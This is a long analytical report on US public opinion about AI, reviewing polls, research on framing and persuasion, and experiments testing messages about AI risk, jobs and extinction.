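Politics might also influence who becomes a regular user. In a March poll by YouGov (2026), 28% of people who called themselves very conservative used AI regularly, compared with 18% of the very liberal, although the very liberal were more likely to have tried it. But politics can't explain much of the gap in Annenberg's summer figures, because about a third of both Democrats and Republicans were heavy users.

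### The familiarity hypothesis and its test on nanotechnology

The familiarity hypothesis is the idea that support for a technology grows as people learn about it. It comes from polls in the 2000s about nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. Few people knew much about it, but those who did mostly thought its benefits outweighed its risks, so some researchers expected everyone else to reach the same view in time, according to *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), an article in *Nature Nanotechnology* by Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and colleagues.

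*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, a 2008 working paper by Braman, Kahan and colleagues, gives the full account of their experiment. In December 2006 they recruited 1,862 American adults from an online panel. About 1,500 read only a short, neutral definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read, in random order, a paragraph about its benefits, such as food containers that kill bacteria and new ways to treat disease, and a paragraph about its possible risks, such as particles that might be harmful to inhale and monitoring devices too small to see. Everyone then said whether the risks or the benefits were greater, on a scale from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks). Because the experiment compared separate groups instead of questioning the same people before and after, nobody could change their answer just to seem open-minded.

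The researchers also used 30 questions to place people on two scales of values, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. They expected individualists to play down technological risks, because taking those risks seriously might justify restricting markets. They expected egalitarians and communitarians to see danger more readily in what industry produces.

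| Average rating (higher means more favourable) | Definition only | Definition, benefits and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| People who had heard little or nothing before | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

Information did not change average opinion, even among the people who knew least and whose views had the most room to change, but it did drive the groups apart. Given only a definition, egalitarian communitarians were if anything slightly more favourable than hierarchical individualists. After reading the same two paragraphs, the individualists became more favourable and the communitarians less so, leaving a gap of about a quarter of a point.

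Among people who read only the definition, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, against 47% of those unfamiliar with it. The familiar people were also less worried about many other things, including mad cow disease, nuclear power, private gun ownership and pornography. Reading about nanotechnology can't have reassured them about mad cow disease, so it is much more likely that a certain kind of person both worries less and reads about new technology. Braman and colleagues estimated that a white man with a doctorate and strongly individualist values had a 63% chance of having heard at least some information about nanotechnology, compared with 10% for an otherwise average black American. Kahan told Pew Charitable Trusts (2008) that people who read the polls as showing that familiarity breeds approval "have been confusing cause with effect".

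This is good evidence against the familiarity hypothesis, but weaker evidence for the split by values. The shifts were about 0.16 points on a four-point scale. The extra paragraphs went to 350 people, an average of fewer than 100 for each of the four combinations of values, and the researchers used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance. Reading two paragraphs in an online survey is also very different from following the news for several years.

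Selection of this kind could explain why people who had heard a lot about AI were so relaxed in 2022, when they were only a quarter of adults. As the group grew, it would have taken in more people with ordinary worries. But the newcomers can't plausibly explain all of the change in 2023. In December 2022, 26 of every 100 adults had heard a lot about AI, and 8 of those 26 were mostly concerned. By August, the group had grown by 7. Even if every newcomer had been mostly concerned and nobody had left the group, that would have made 15 of 33, or about 46%, and the real figure was 47%. Many of the people who had already heard a lot in 2022 must have become more worried too.

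People also use AI knowingly, unlike nanotechnology. Someone can wear a sunscreen with nanoparticles in it and learn nothing about nanotechnology, but asking a chatbot about a rash teaches them something about chatbots, good or bad. Experience may therefore change minds in a way that reading two paragraphs did not. To find out, a pollster would need to follow people from before they first used AI and compare them with similar people who never started.

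### Are the parties separating?

If information about AI has the same effect as it did in the nanotechnology experiment, Americans should split by values, and so roughly by party, as they become familiar with the subject. By June 2025, however, the parties had converged. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) shows that Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021. In 2023, 59% of them were mostly concerned, compared with 46% of Democrats. By June 2025 the Republican figure had fallen to 50% and the Democratic one had risen to 51%, up from 31% in 2021. A 2025 study by Clearer Thinking, a research group that builds online tools for better reasoning, likewise found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. All the demographic factors it tested together explained only 8% of the variation.

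A partisan gap has since opened in the other direction on some questions. In late September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The parties' views on the speed of AI development were close together in a YouGov (2026) poll around the start of June, but far apart in an AP-NORC poll in September.

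| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center, June 2025) | 51% | 50% |
| Lack confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly (Pew Research Center, February 2026) | 65% | 53% |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, May–June 2026) | 71% | 66% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026) | 80% | 58% |
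| Risks of AI are very serious (YouGov, September 2026) | 53% | 29% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, reported by the Associated Press, September 2026) | about 75% | about 50% |

The two questions on speed are not reliable evidence of a trend, although the gap was 5 points on the first and about 25 on the second, four months later. Different pollsters asked them, and nearly everyone took a position in AP-NORC's poll, while some of YouGov's respondents did not. The gap on "very serious" may also exaggerate the distance between the parties, because it counts only the strongest answer. It leaves out a Republican who considers the risks fairly serious but includes a Democrat who is only slightly more worried.

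In September, heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, and President Trump opposed one, arguing that it would give China an advantage. This could have divided opinion, because many voters who have no firm view of a subject adopt the view of politicians they trust. If that happened here, Republicans who had been uneasy about AI in the spring may have become less willing to say it was moving too fast, but none of these polls followed the same people through those months.

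Pew's repeated questions are better evidence of a change, and they point to one that began earlier. In 2024, nearly equal shares of Republicans (60%) and Democrats (59%) lacked confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. By February 2026, Democrats were 12 points more distrustful than Republicans. The share without confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. That reversal probably has as much to do with the change of president as with AI. The change of president is a weaker explanation for the split over companies, although the companies' dealings with the administration may have affected it. The Washington Times (2026) reported a similar split in the Axios Harris reputation rankings, in which the two parties had viewed AI companies about equally in 2024. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely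 to worry about AI ending humanity* also reports a growing ideological difference over extinction.

On other questions, opinion in both parties has moved in the same direction. In Annenberg's figures, opposition to local data centres rose between spring and summer from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI also rose a little in both parties. In AP-NORC's September poll, most Democrats and most Republicans wanted the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers. They differed more over what to weigh against those aims. Republicans put more importance on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats put more on the environment. For now, a politician of either party who proposes a safety rule can expect more support than opposition from their own voters, but a proposal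 to slow AI down would be less popular with Republicans.

Polls disagree about which party benefits. The AP-NORC poll found the two parties nearly level, with more people trusting neither than either one. Even among the parties' own supporters, only about half thought their party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten trusted neither, the Associated Press reported. A few days earlier, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* had described a "significant advantage" for the Democrats among 1,074 likely voters. Likely voters are a different group from all adults, and the answer choices can matter even more. Letting people say "neither" or "both equally" removes those whose weak preferences would otherwise create a lead.

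Naming politicians in a survey question quickly brings out party loyalty. In the spring, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election, would have done a better or worse job than Trump of regulating AI. Among Democrats, 73% said better, and among Republicans, 68% said worse. The answers were nearly as lopsided on AI as on immigration and the economy, which the parties have fought over for decades. Still, 24% of all adults expected no difference on AI, more than on any of the seven other issues in the survey. Many Americans haven't yet linked AI to a party, but they can do so quickly when given a reason.

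### Fear of losing control in the autumn polls

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that, after the warnings of September 2026, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm.

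A pollster could therefore survey the same respondents in the same week and report that either three quarters or one third of Americans fear rogue AI. As with ratings and rankings of political issues, the rating gives the higher figure. The forced-choice figure leaves out everyone who is more worried about the other danger, including people who are very worried about both.

This is a good reason to be wary of a reported but unconfirmed fall in concern about losing control of AI, from 67% to 36%, in surveys by the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of AI risk. A 31-point drop would be startling if both surveys had asked the same question in the same way, since no national measure of worry about AI described here has fallen by nearly that much. But Quinnipiac's two questions produced results 40 points apart, so switching from a rating question to a choice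 question could explain the drop without anyone becoming less afraid. Unless the wording and answer options match, the two numbers are not evidence of a trend.

Quinnipiac did repeat one question from its March poll. In September, 53% of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% thought the opposite, little changed from March. Concern about the pace of AI was strong but also not obviously new. When Quinnipiac asked what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. That total of 77% is higher than the 64% who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, perhaps because people who are fairly comfortable with the present speed will still accept some delay if they think it improves safety. In a YouGov poll in May, well before the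 September warnings, 71% already thought AI was moving too fast.

The preference for blaming humans may affect what kind of regulation people support. Someone who mainly fears a criminal or a foreign government using a powerful chatbot may want tighter rules on who can use it, while someone who fears the system itself would want limits on what companies build, even for honest customers. Both would probably tell Pew they are "more concerned than excited" about AI.

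## Whether first impressions of an unfamiliar issue last

First impressions of an unfamiliar issue usually fade within days or weeks if people hear nothing more about it. A rival message that arrives after that tends to influence them more than the first one did. Early opinions last longer among people who keep hearing the same argument, who hear no reply to it, or who make up their minds as they listen. Once party leaders and wealthy donors take up a national issue, few voters fit any of these descriptions.

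### How people form an opinion on something they hardly know

John Zaller, a political scientist, set out the most influential account of this in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). The receive-accept-sample model has three steps:

1. A person receives a message, meaning that they come across it and understand it. People who follow politics closely receive many more messages than people who don't.
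2. They accept or reject it. People tend to reject messages that conflict with their values or their party, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. A voter who distrusts big companies may accept a company's argument without knowing where it came from.
3. When someone asks for their opinion, they think of a few of the considerations they have accepted (reasons for leaning one way or the other) and answer on that basis.

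Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued that most survey answers reflect whatever thoughts are most accessible at that moment, especially ideas that the questionnaire or recent events have just raised. This is a more charitable explanation of many apparent non-attitudes, because someone who contradicts last year's answer may have real reasons on both sides and have thought of a different one first. In this model, a new message seldom converts anyone, but it adds a consideration that changes the odds of each answer over the long run. Someone who would have opposed a local data centre on seven days out of ten might now oppose it on five.

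The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they then accept it. The invented figures below illustrate this for an argument that conflicts with people's values, such as a case for strict AI rules made to voters who dislike regulation. The quiet version of the argument appears in a few newspapers and podcasts, and the loud version appears throughout the media.

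| Attention to politics | Accept it if they receive it | Receive the quiet version | Change their minds | Receive the loud version | Change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 10% | 8% | 70% | 56% |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 25% | 90% | 45% |
| High | 20% | 90% | 18% | 95% | 19% |

The quiet version changes the most minds in the middle group (0.50 × 0.50 = 25%). Inattentive people would be easy to persuade, but nine in ten never hear it. Nearly all attentive people hear it, but most recognise it as something their side opposes. People in the middle are fairly likely to hear it and often don't know enough to resist it. The loud version reaches most of the inattentive group, who then change their views more than anyone else. The most attentive hardly react because they had already heard the argument.

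Moderately attentive people won't always change their views the most, even when a message gets little coverage. If an argument suits people's values, or leaders on all sides endorse it, the most attentive people have no reason to reject it, and they change their views the most because they hear the most about it.

The 10% figure in the table may matter most for a campaign that starts early and small. Most inattentive voters will have no first impression of the issue when the high-profile campaign begins, so they will get one from that campaign's funders.

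### A test in Canada's free-trade election

Canada's parties fought the 1988 election mainly over a proposed free-trade agreement with the United States, which the Conservatives supported and the Liberals and New Democrats opposed. The agreement was technical and unfamiliar, and both sides got plenty of coverage. *The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005) tests Zaller's theory on this campaign, using interviews with 3,609 voters, about 80 a day for 47 days.

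The results supported the first step of the model. Among the third of voters who knew most about politics, 65% could say where the parties stood on ties with the United States, compared with 30% of the third who knew least. The results did not support the second step, because among people who knew the parties' positions, the most aware were no better than anyone else at matching their view of the agreement to their party and their general outlook.

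The campaign also changed opinion a great deal. Dobrzynska and Blais looked at voters whose party or attitude to the United States inclined them against the deal. Over the seven-week campaign, the estimated probability that such a voter supported the deal fell by 66 percentage points for the least aware and by 55 points for the most aware. These figures come from a statistical model, and different people were interviewed each day, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its exact size.

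The test also exposed a weakness in the theory. Its predictions depend on how intense and how familiar a message is, and there is no agreed way to measure either. Defenders of the model can therefore explain almost any result afterwards by saying the campaign was more intense or less familiar than it had seemed. The made-up table above has the same problem, since different acceptance rates could make any of the three groups move most. The model is more useful for considering who will hear a message and who will recognise it as hostile than for predicting how opinion will change.

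### Evidence that early messages stick

The experiments closest to the case of AI are about other new technologies. In *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions about Emergent Technologies* (2011), James Druckman and Toby Bolsen studied opinions about carbon nanotubes and genetically modified food. They tested frames, ways of presenting an issue that make some considerations matter more than others. One frame presented nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon, as a source of cheaper energy, and another as a health risk. Some versions also cited a scientific finding, such as that mice injected with large quantities of nanotubes reacted as they would to asbestos.

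A frame that cited a study was hardly more persuasive than one that only made the argument, and factual knowledge affected people's opinions no more than background factors such as their values did. A group that uses careful evidence to shape opinion early may therefore do no better than a rival with a good story and no evidence.

In the part of the research on genetically modified food, people gave an opinion and, about ten days later, read three pieces of information. One was favourable (the food could help fight disease), one unfavourable (it might harm long-term health) and one neutral (a point about economics). People who had initially supported the food thought the favourable information was strong and the unfavourable information weak, and they read the neutral point as a benefit. Opponents did the reverse. A separate group, whom the researchers had encouraged to consider all perspectives,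 judged all three relevant.

So people interpret new information in light of the opinion they already have, but this doesn't show that whoever reaches them first can choose that opinion. Supporters and opponents may already have had different values, as in the nanotechnology experiment by Kahan's team, and their first opinions may only have reflected those values. Ten days is also short compared with the years between an early AI campaign and a major law.

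Better evidence for first movers comes from *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* (Druckman, Fein and Leeper, 2012), which followed opinions on health care policy over several rounds and let some participants choose their own articles in between. Most researchers instead give each participant a message, although in ordinary life people can choose to read something else. The participants who chose their articles kept the opinion they had formed from the first frame and rejected the later, opposing one. The effect was about as strong as when the researchers repeated the first frame several times.

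When first impressions last, it is probably because people who accept an argument look for more like it, and so repeat it to themselves without further effort from the campaigner. This only happens if they are interested enough to look. An engineer who reads about AI every week might keep a first impression for years, but someone who hears one alarming radio item and never looks for another gets no such repetition.

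### Pretreatment

Earlier exposure can also weaken the effect of a later message, which researchers call "pretreatment". An experimenter's message may have little effect because participants have already absorbed it from the news or formed opinions too firm for it to change.

The first of these can make an argument look less effective than it is. Suppose an argument persuades 10% of people who hear it for the first time, but 60 of every 100 people in an experiment have already heard it. The experiment can then persuade only 10% of the remaining 40, so it will find an effect of 4 points instead of 10. The argument also persuaded some of the other 60, but that doesn't show up in the results because it happened before the experiment, and equally in the groups that did and didn't get the message.

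Druckman and Thomas Leeper, in *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments* (2012), controlled what people saw beforehand in one study and used a real earlier debate in another. They distinguished people who keep reacting to each new message from "dogmatic" people who stick with their first conclusion. Averaging the two groups can hide this difference, because the average will show a modest shift in opinion even if half the sample shifted a lot and the other half not at all.

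An early campaigner can try to produce this resistance deliberately. Bolsen and Druckman (2015), in *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, warned some Americans that others would try to politicise the science on carbon nanotubes or on fracking, the extraction of oil and gas by fracturing rock. The warnings weakened the effect of politicised messages and increased the influence of scientific consensus. In a survey experiment, though, everyone assigned a warning receives it. A real campaign would have to reach people before its opponents did, perhaps months before, and many of those people would miss the warning or forget it.

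### Evidence that they fade

Dennis Chong and Druckman tested order and timing most directly, in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010). One of their two experiments was about the Patriot Act, the American surveillance law passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some people read that it helped prevent terrorism and others that it threatened civil liberties. The other was about a plan to limit urban growth, with arguments about protecting open space on one side and about economic costs on the other.

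When people read opposing messages at the same time, the effects roughly cancelled out. When people read them days or weeks apart, most gave more weight to the second because the effect of the first had faded. On this evidence, a campaigner with one message to send would do better to send it last.

The exceptions were people who formed a judgement as they read. They update their opinion when they learn something new, and can forget the reasons for it but still hold it. Others form an opinion when someone asks, as in the last step of Zaller's model, using whatever they remember, which is mostly recent. Chong and Druckman encouraged some participants to evaluate the messages as they read, and also used a questionnaire to find people who do so by habit. People who formed a judgement as they read had more stable opinions and gave more weight to the earlier message.

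The effects of campaign advertising also fade quickly outside the laboratory. In 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let political scientists randomise when and how heavily its television advertising ran in different areas. The experiment included about $2 million of broadcast advertising, and pollsters interviewed roughly 1,000 registered voters a day. Alan Gerber and colleagues, in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), estimated that the heaviest week of advertising raised Perry's support by about five points, but that almost all of this gain was gone a week later.

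Seth Hill, Zaller and two colleagues found slightly longer-lasting effects in *How Quickly We Forget* (2013), which covered the 2000 presidential election and the state and congressional races of 2006. Most of the effect of advertising disappeared quickly, but part of it lasted at least six weeks in the presidential race. Advertising moved more voters in the lower-level races, where they presumably knew less about the candidates, but its effect there faded faster and more completely. When voters are easy to persuade because they know little, the effect may also fade quickly.

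If an early campaign raises support for a policy by 10 points and half of the remaining gain wears off each week, only 0.6 points are left after four weeks. A rival who gains 4 points in the final week would then be well ahead. To keep the full 10 points, the first campaigner would have to win back 5 points every week. Real decay is less regular, but the effort needed to maintain an early lead is easy to underestimate.

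*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2018) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. On average, campaign contact and advertising had no effect on which candidate people chose. Researchers who measured the effect immediately sometimes found that contact long before election day had persuaded voters, but the effect faded.

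Voters' choice of candidate is unusually hard to change, since most voters in a general election already have a party to go by. Some persuasion on social questions lasts longer. In an experiment in Miami, Broockman and Kalla (2016) found that a conversation of about ten minutes at the door reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The canvassers asked voters to talk about times when others had judged them for being different. This approach takes a lot of effort, but unlike most advertisements, it makes people think the subject through, as Chong and Druckman's participants with more stable opinions did.

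### Party leaders can override earlier views

An opinion that has lasted through months of argument may still change when a party leader takes a position. This is hard to detect in an ordinary poll, because voters who agree with a leader may be following that leader or may have chosen one who already agreed with them. Zaller reports that, among the best-informed quarter of registered voters in a 2008 survey, 84% of those who favoured higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27% of those who didn't favour the taxes. A view on tax doesn't logically require a view on abortion, so people seem to be adopting a party's whole set of positions. Shared values could also explain the pattern, and one survey can't separate the two explanations.

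Panel studies can show whether people adopt their leader's views, because they record what people thought before they learned the leader's position. Gabriel Lenz used them in *Follow the Leader?* (2012). In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush wanted workers to be able to invest part of their Social Security contributions privately, and Al Gore opposed this. Many voters learned of the disagreement only during the campaign. They mostly adopted the view of the candidate they already preferred, rather than switching to the candidate who shared their own view.

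In *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (2021), Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard studied a case where people already had views. A Danish party suddenly reversed its position on two prominent welfare issues during a five-wave panel survey. Its supporters changed their opinions immediately and substantially, even when the new position contradicted what they had said before. An early campaign that had won those voters over would have lost many of them in a few days, even though the arguments had not changed.

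But the opinions that people adopt from party leaders may have little effect on how they vote. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) called Lenz's work perhaps the most ironclad evidence that presidents and candidates can lead their supporters on major issues. He also highlighted Lenz's finding that partisans give these adopted views little weight when voting: "They parrot the party line, but do not vote it." A party leader could therefore reverse the results of a poll on AI regulation without changing the issue's salience.

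Leaders can't change every public opinion. Zaller considers racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes examples of opinion that leaders have often found easier to follow than to change. Some of this opinion may not appear in polls until events bring it out. In 1963, President Kennedy believed that voters would remove him if South Vietnam fell to communism, and he acted on that belief, although polls at the time didn't show that voters cared so deeply. If politicians think that worry about AI is similar, they may avoid contradicting it. The public will then have influenced its leaders first, even if a later poll shows voters repeating what the leaders said.

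In *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook tested how Americans judged an energy law when they knew which politicians supported it. People relied less on their party when the researchers gave them a reason to form an accurate opinion, or when some members of each party supported the law. Saying that the two parties broadly agreed on the law did not have the same effect. Getting some members of each party to sponsor an AI bill may therefore give voters a reason to consider the bill itself.

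### When the first mover keeps an advantage

The experiments disagree less than they seem to. Opinions lasted when people kept hearing the first argument, chose to read more of it, or formed a judgement as they read. They faded when people received one message, turned to other things and then heard the other side. The first side to make its case also does well if no opponent appears, even if its message fades, because no opposing message replaces it. A lack of opposition is possible for a technical rule that no company minds much, but unlikely for one that would cost the industry billions.

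AI is now too familiar for the simplest version of the first-mover argument to apply. Public concern has held steady since 2023, but new models, new warnings and people's own experience have reinforced it throughout, so repetition could explain the stability as well as a lasting first impression could. Either way, general unease about AI is probably fairly hard to dislodge by now.

Views on particular policies are much less settled. Many adults can't say whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulation, and presumably even more have no view on licensing powerful models or making developers liable for harm. A small early campaign on such questions would mostly reach people who already follow the subject. A later, heavily funded campaign would reach many voters for the first time, and its message would be the most recent one they had heard when they voted. Their party's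 leaders could also tell them which side to take.

An early campaigner could respond by saving some money for the end, or by spending steadily enough to keep an argument in people's minds. Both are expensive, and a richer opponent can do the same. Influencing the positions party leaders adopt may be cheaper. Zaller now describes parties as coalitions of interest groups and activists who want particular policies and help choose candidates committed to them. If that is right, a group that persuades a party before it has taken a side on AI could affect voters years later, when they hear the position from a politician they trust. Zaller admits he has nothing like strong evidence for this account. The approach is also risky for an issue on which voters in both parties still largely agree, because if one party adopts the cause, the other party's voters have a reason to reject it.

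## What messages about AI risk have done when tested

Warnings that AI could wipe out humanity make people think AI is more capable of doing so, but don't clearly make them take AI's present harms less seriously. These warnings seem poor at getting people to act, though. Messages about extinction came last both in a British trial and in an American message test that compared extinction with other harms. Warnings about jobs have raised support for government action, but in a three-country experiment no effect remained about two months later.

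Campaigners often treat four different outcomes as one: belief that a risk is real, worry about it, policy support (wanting the government to address it), and action, which means signing, donating, marching or writing to a representative. People can believe in a risk without worrying about it, or worry about it but see no law that would help. All four also differ from salience, since someone can sign a petition about AI and still vote based on the cost of living.

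### Belief in extinction and in present harms

Critics of extinction warnings argue that talk of speculative catastrophe draws attention away from bias, deepfakes and other harm that AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 American and 1,500 British participants. One group read five news headlines and opening lines about AI catastrophe, another read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

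The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks effects that were still statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
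| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen. Only one of the six ratings fell, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The June experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one chosen at random, found no such drop. People also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, even right after reading about catastrophe.

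This answers only part of the critics' objection. The experiments tested whether individuals take present harms less seriously, while the critics are at least as concerned about newspapers, research budgets and governments. A person can rate two dangers equally high, but a parliamentary committee that spends its morning on extinction has less time for facial recognition. Hoes put the result cautiously in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Zvi Mowshowitz went further in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, arguing that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false.

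Hoes and Gilardi describe their results as being about "concern", but their questions about capability, likelihood and impact measure belief. Someone can rate the impact of extinction as high, which is hard to dispute, without worrying about it.

Beliefs can change much more in a willing audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard science talk that included a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the probability of existential risk, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most. But the respondents had chosen to attend a talk on AI risk, and half of them already put the probability at 50% or more, so the result is weak evidence about voters who would not have gone.

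The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, began testing this kind of persuasion in December 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared. It asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, and counted them as aware of the risk if they named AI, robots or computers. In *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, Alexia Georgiadis studied how media coverage affected awareness in the two countries. In later work in 2023, the Observatory compared articles with videos and asked whether people would vote for a moratorium on AI development.

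These early studies treated awareness of extinction risk as a campaign's main goal. Their method made success fairly easy to find, because someone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction will probably remember AI when asked to list extinction risks, even if the video was unconvincing. A reader of Georgiadis's summary also warned that participants on the recruitment site Prolific are unusually liberal and well-educated, so unweighted results from the site may not apply to the whole public.

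### Support for policy

The largest test of whether messages change policy support used messages about jobs. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Most participants read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, while a control group read none. The optimistic statement promised growth and new jobs, the pessimistic one warned of job losses and worse working conditions, and the balanced one combined the two and said the future was uncertain.

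| Statement | Want politicians to intervene on AI and automation | Willing to sign one of three petitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3.0 points lower |
| Balanced | 4.0 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | no significant change |

The pessimistic statement increased demand for government action, but it did not make people more willing to sign anything and did little to settle what the government should do. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education policies, by similar amounts. Thinking about AI for a few minutes may have been enough to cause this increase.

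The claim in the paper's subtitle that politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential" applies only to the optimistic and balanced statements. On these figures, a campaign that warned of job losses would have increased support for intervention without reducing the number of people willing to sign a petition.

The statements also brought people's views closer together. The pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had started out optimistic, while the optimistic one lowered demand for intervention only among pessimists. In the nanotechnology experiment described earlier, by contrast, the same information made people with different values disagree more. Battiston and colleagues also found no significant difference by political ideology, but they did their fieldwork in 2024, before American party supporters clearly disagreed about how fast AI should develop.

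Fear may do more to convince people that AI is dangerous than to win their support for regulation. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a summary of a University of Oxford master's dissertation, describes an experiment in which 1,200 Americans saw messages with different emotional appeals. Fear and a credible message mattered most for raising people's sense of the risk. Showing that regulation could work seemed to matter even more than fear for increasing support for regulation. This fits Americans' low confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. People could see a frightening message, believe the danger is real, and still think a law would be useless.

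Merely reminding people about AI has had smaller effects. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested this on 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Half first read a short text saying that generative AI could write like a person and that news organisations increasingly used it. Everyone then read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, and half saw it labelled as written by ChatGPT.

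The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. The reminder made this drop smaller, although the researchers had expected it to strengthen people's reaction to the label. It did not change the label's effect on interest in the policy, support for it or concern about misinformation. Perhaps people who have just read that AI writes a lot of news find one more example unremarkable. The researchers call the reminder "salience enhancement", meaning that it brought AI to mind at that moment. They did not test whether AI became a higher political priority, and the text was not a warning about AI risk.

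### Action, and the three barriers to it

In the three-country experiment, about 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% of all participants then signed it on Change.org. Some may have given up because of the extra step, since the survey company allowed the link only on the final screen. The researchers also could not match signatures to the statement each person had read, so the experiment shows how the messages affected people's intentions but not which message produced more signatures.

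Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction is a bad subject for mobilising the public. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, the awareness-raising non-profit, and their two coauthors work elsewhere. All four accept the danger and object only to leading with it. They describe three psychological barriers:

1. **Mortality avoidance.** Reminders of death make people anxious, and people protect themselves by dismissing the message or holding more tightly to what they already believe.
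2. **Exponential growth bias.** People underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling. A forecast in which AI speeds up its own development therefore feels unrealistic.
3. **The self-reference effect.** People remember and engage with information that they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

All three barriers come from older psychology, and Trippenbach and his coauthors did not test any of them on messages about AI. The first fits their other evidence badly. They report that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. Those stories were also about death, and people wanted to read them. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, also moved its audience, which the paper attributes to living memory of bombed cities. In both cases, people seem to have responded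 because they could imagine it happening to them or their children, and the third barrier is the difficulty of imagining that.

A message test on 20 and 21 October 2025 asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times. Messages about jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six themes.

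A test like this can only rank messages against one another. Without a control group, it can't show whether the lowest-ranked message works better than saying nothing, or whether the highest-ranked one would lead anyone to act. The results also depend on the particular messages chosen. One mental-health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, scored so badly that it lowered the average for its whole theme, and only three messages covered extinction. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility, so the winning theme, jobs, might lead more people to take classes than to write to Congress.

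Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, came closer to measuring action. In March 2026 it ran a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, who read about harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay that a technology founder posted on the forum LessWrong, gives these scores for willingness to act:

| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
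| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

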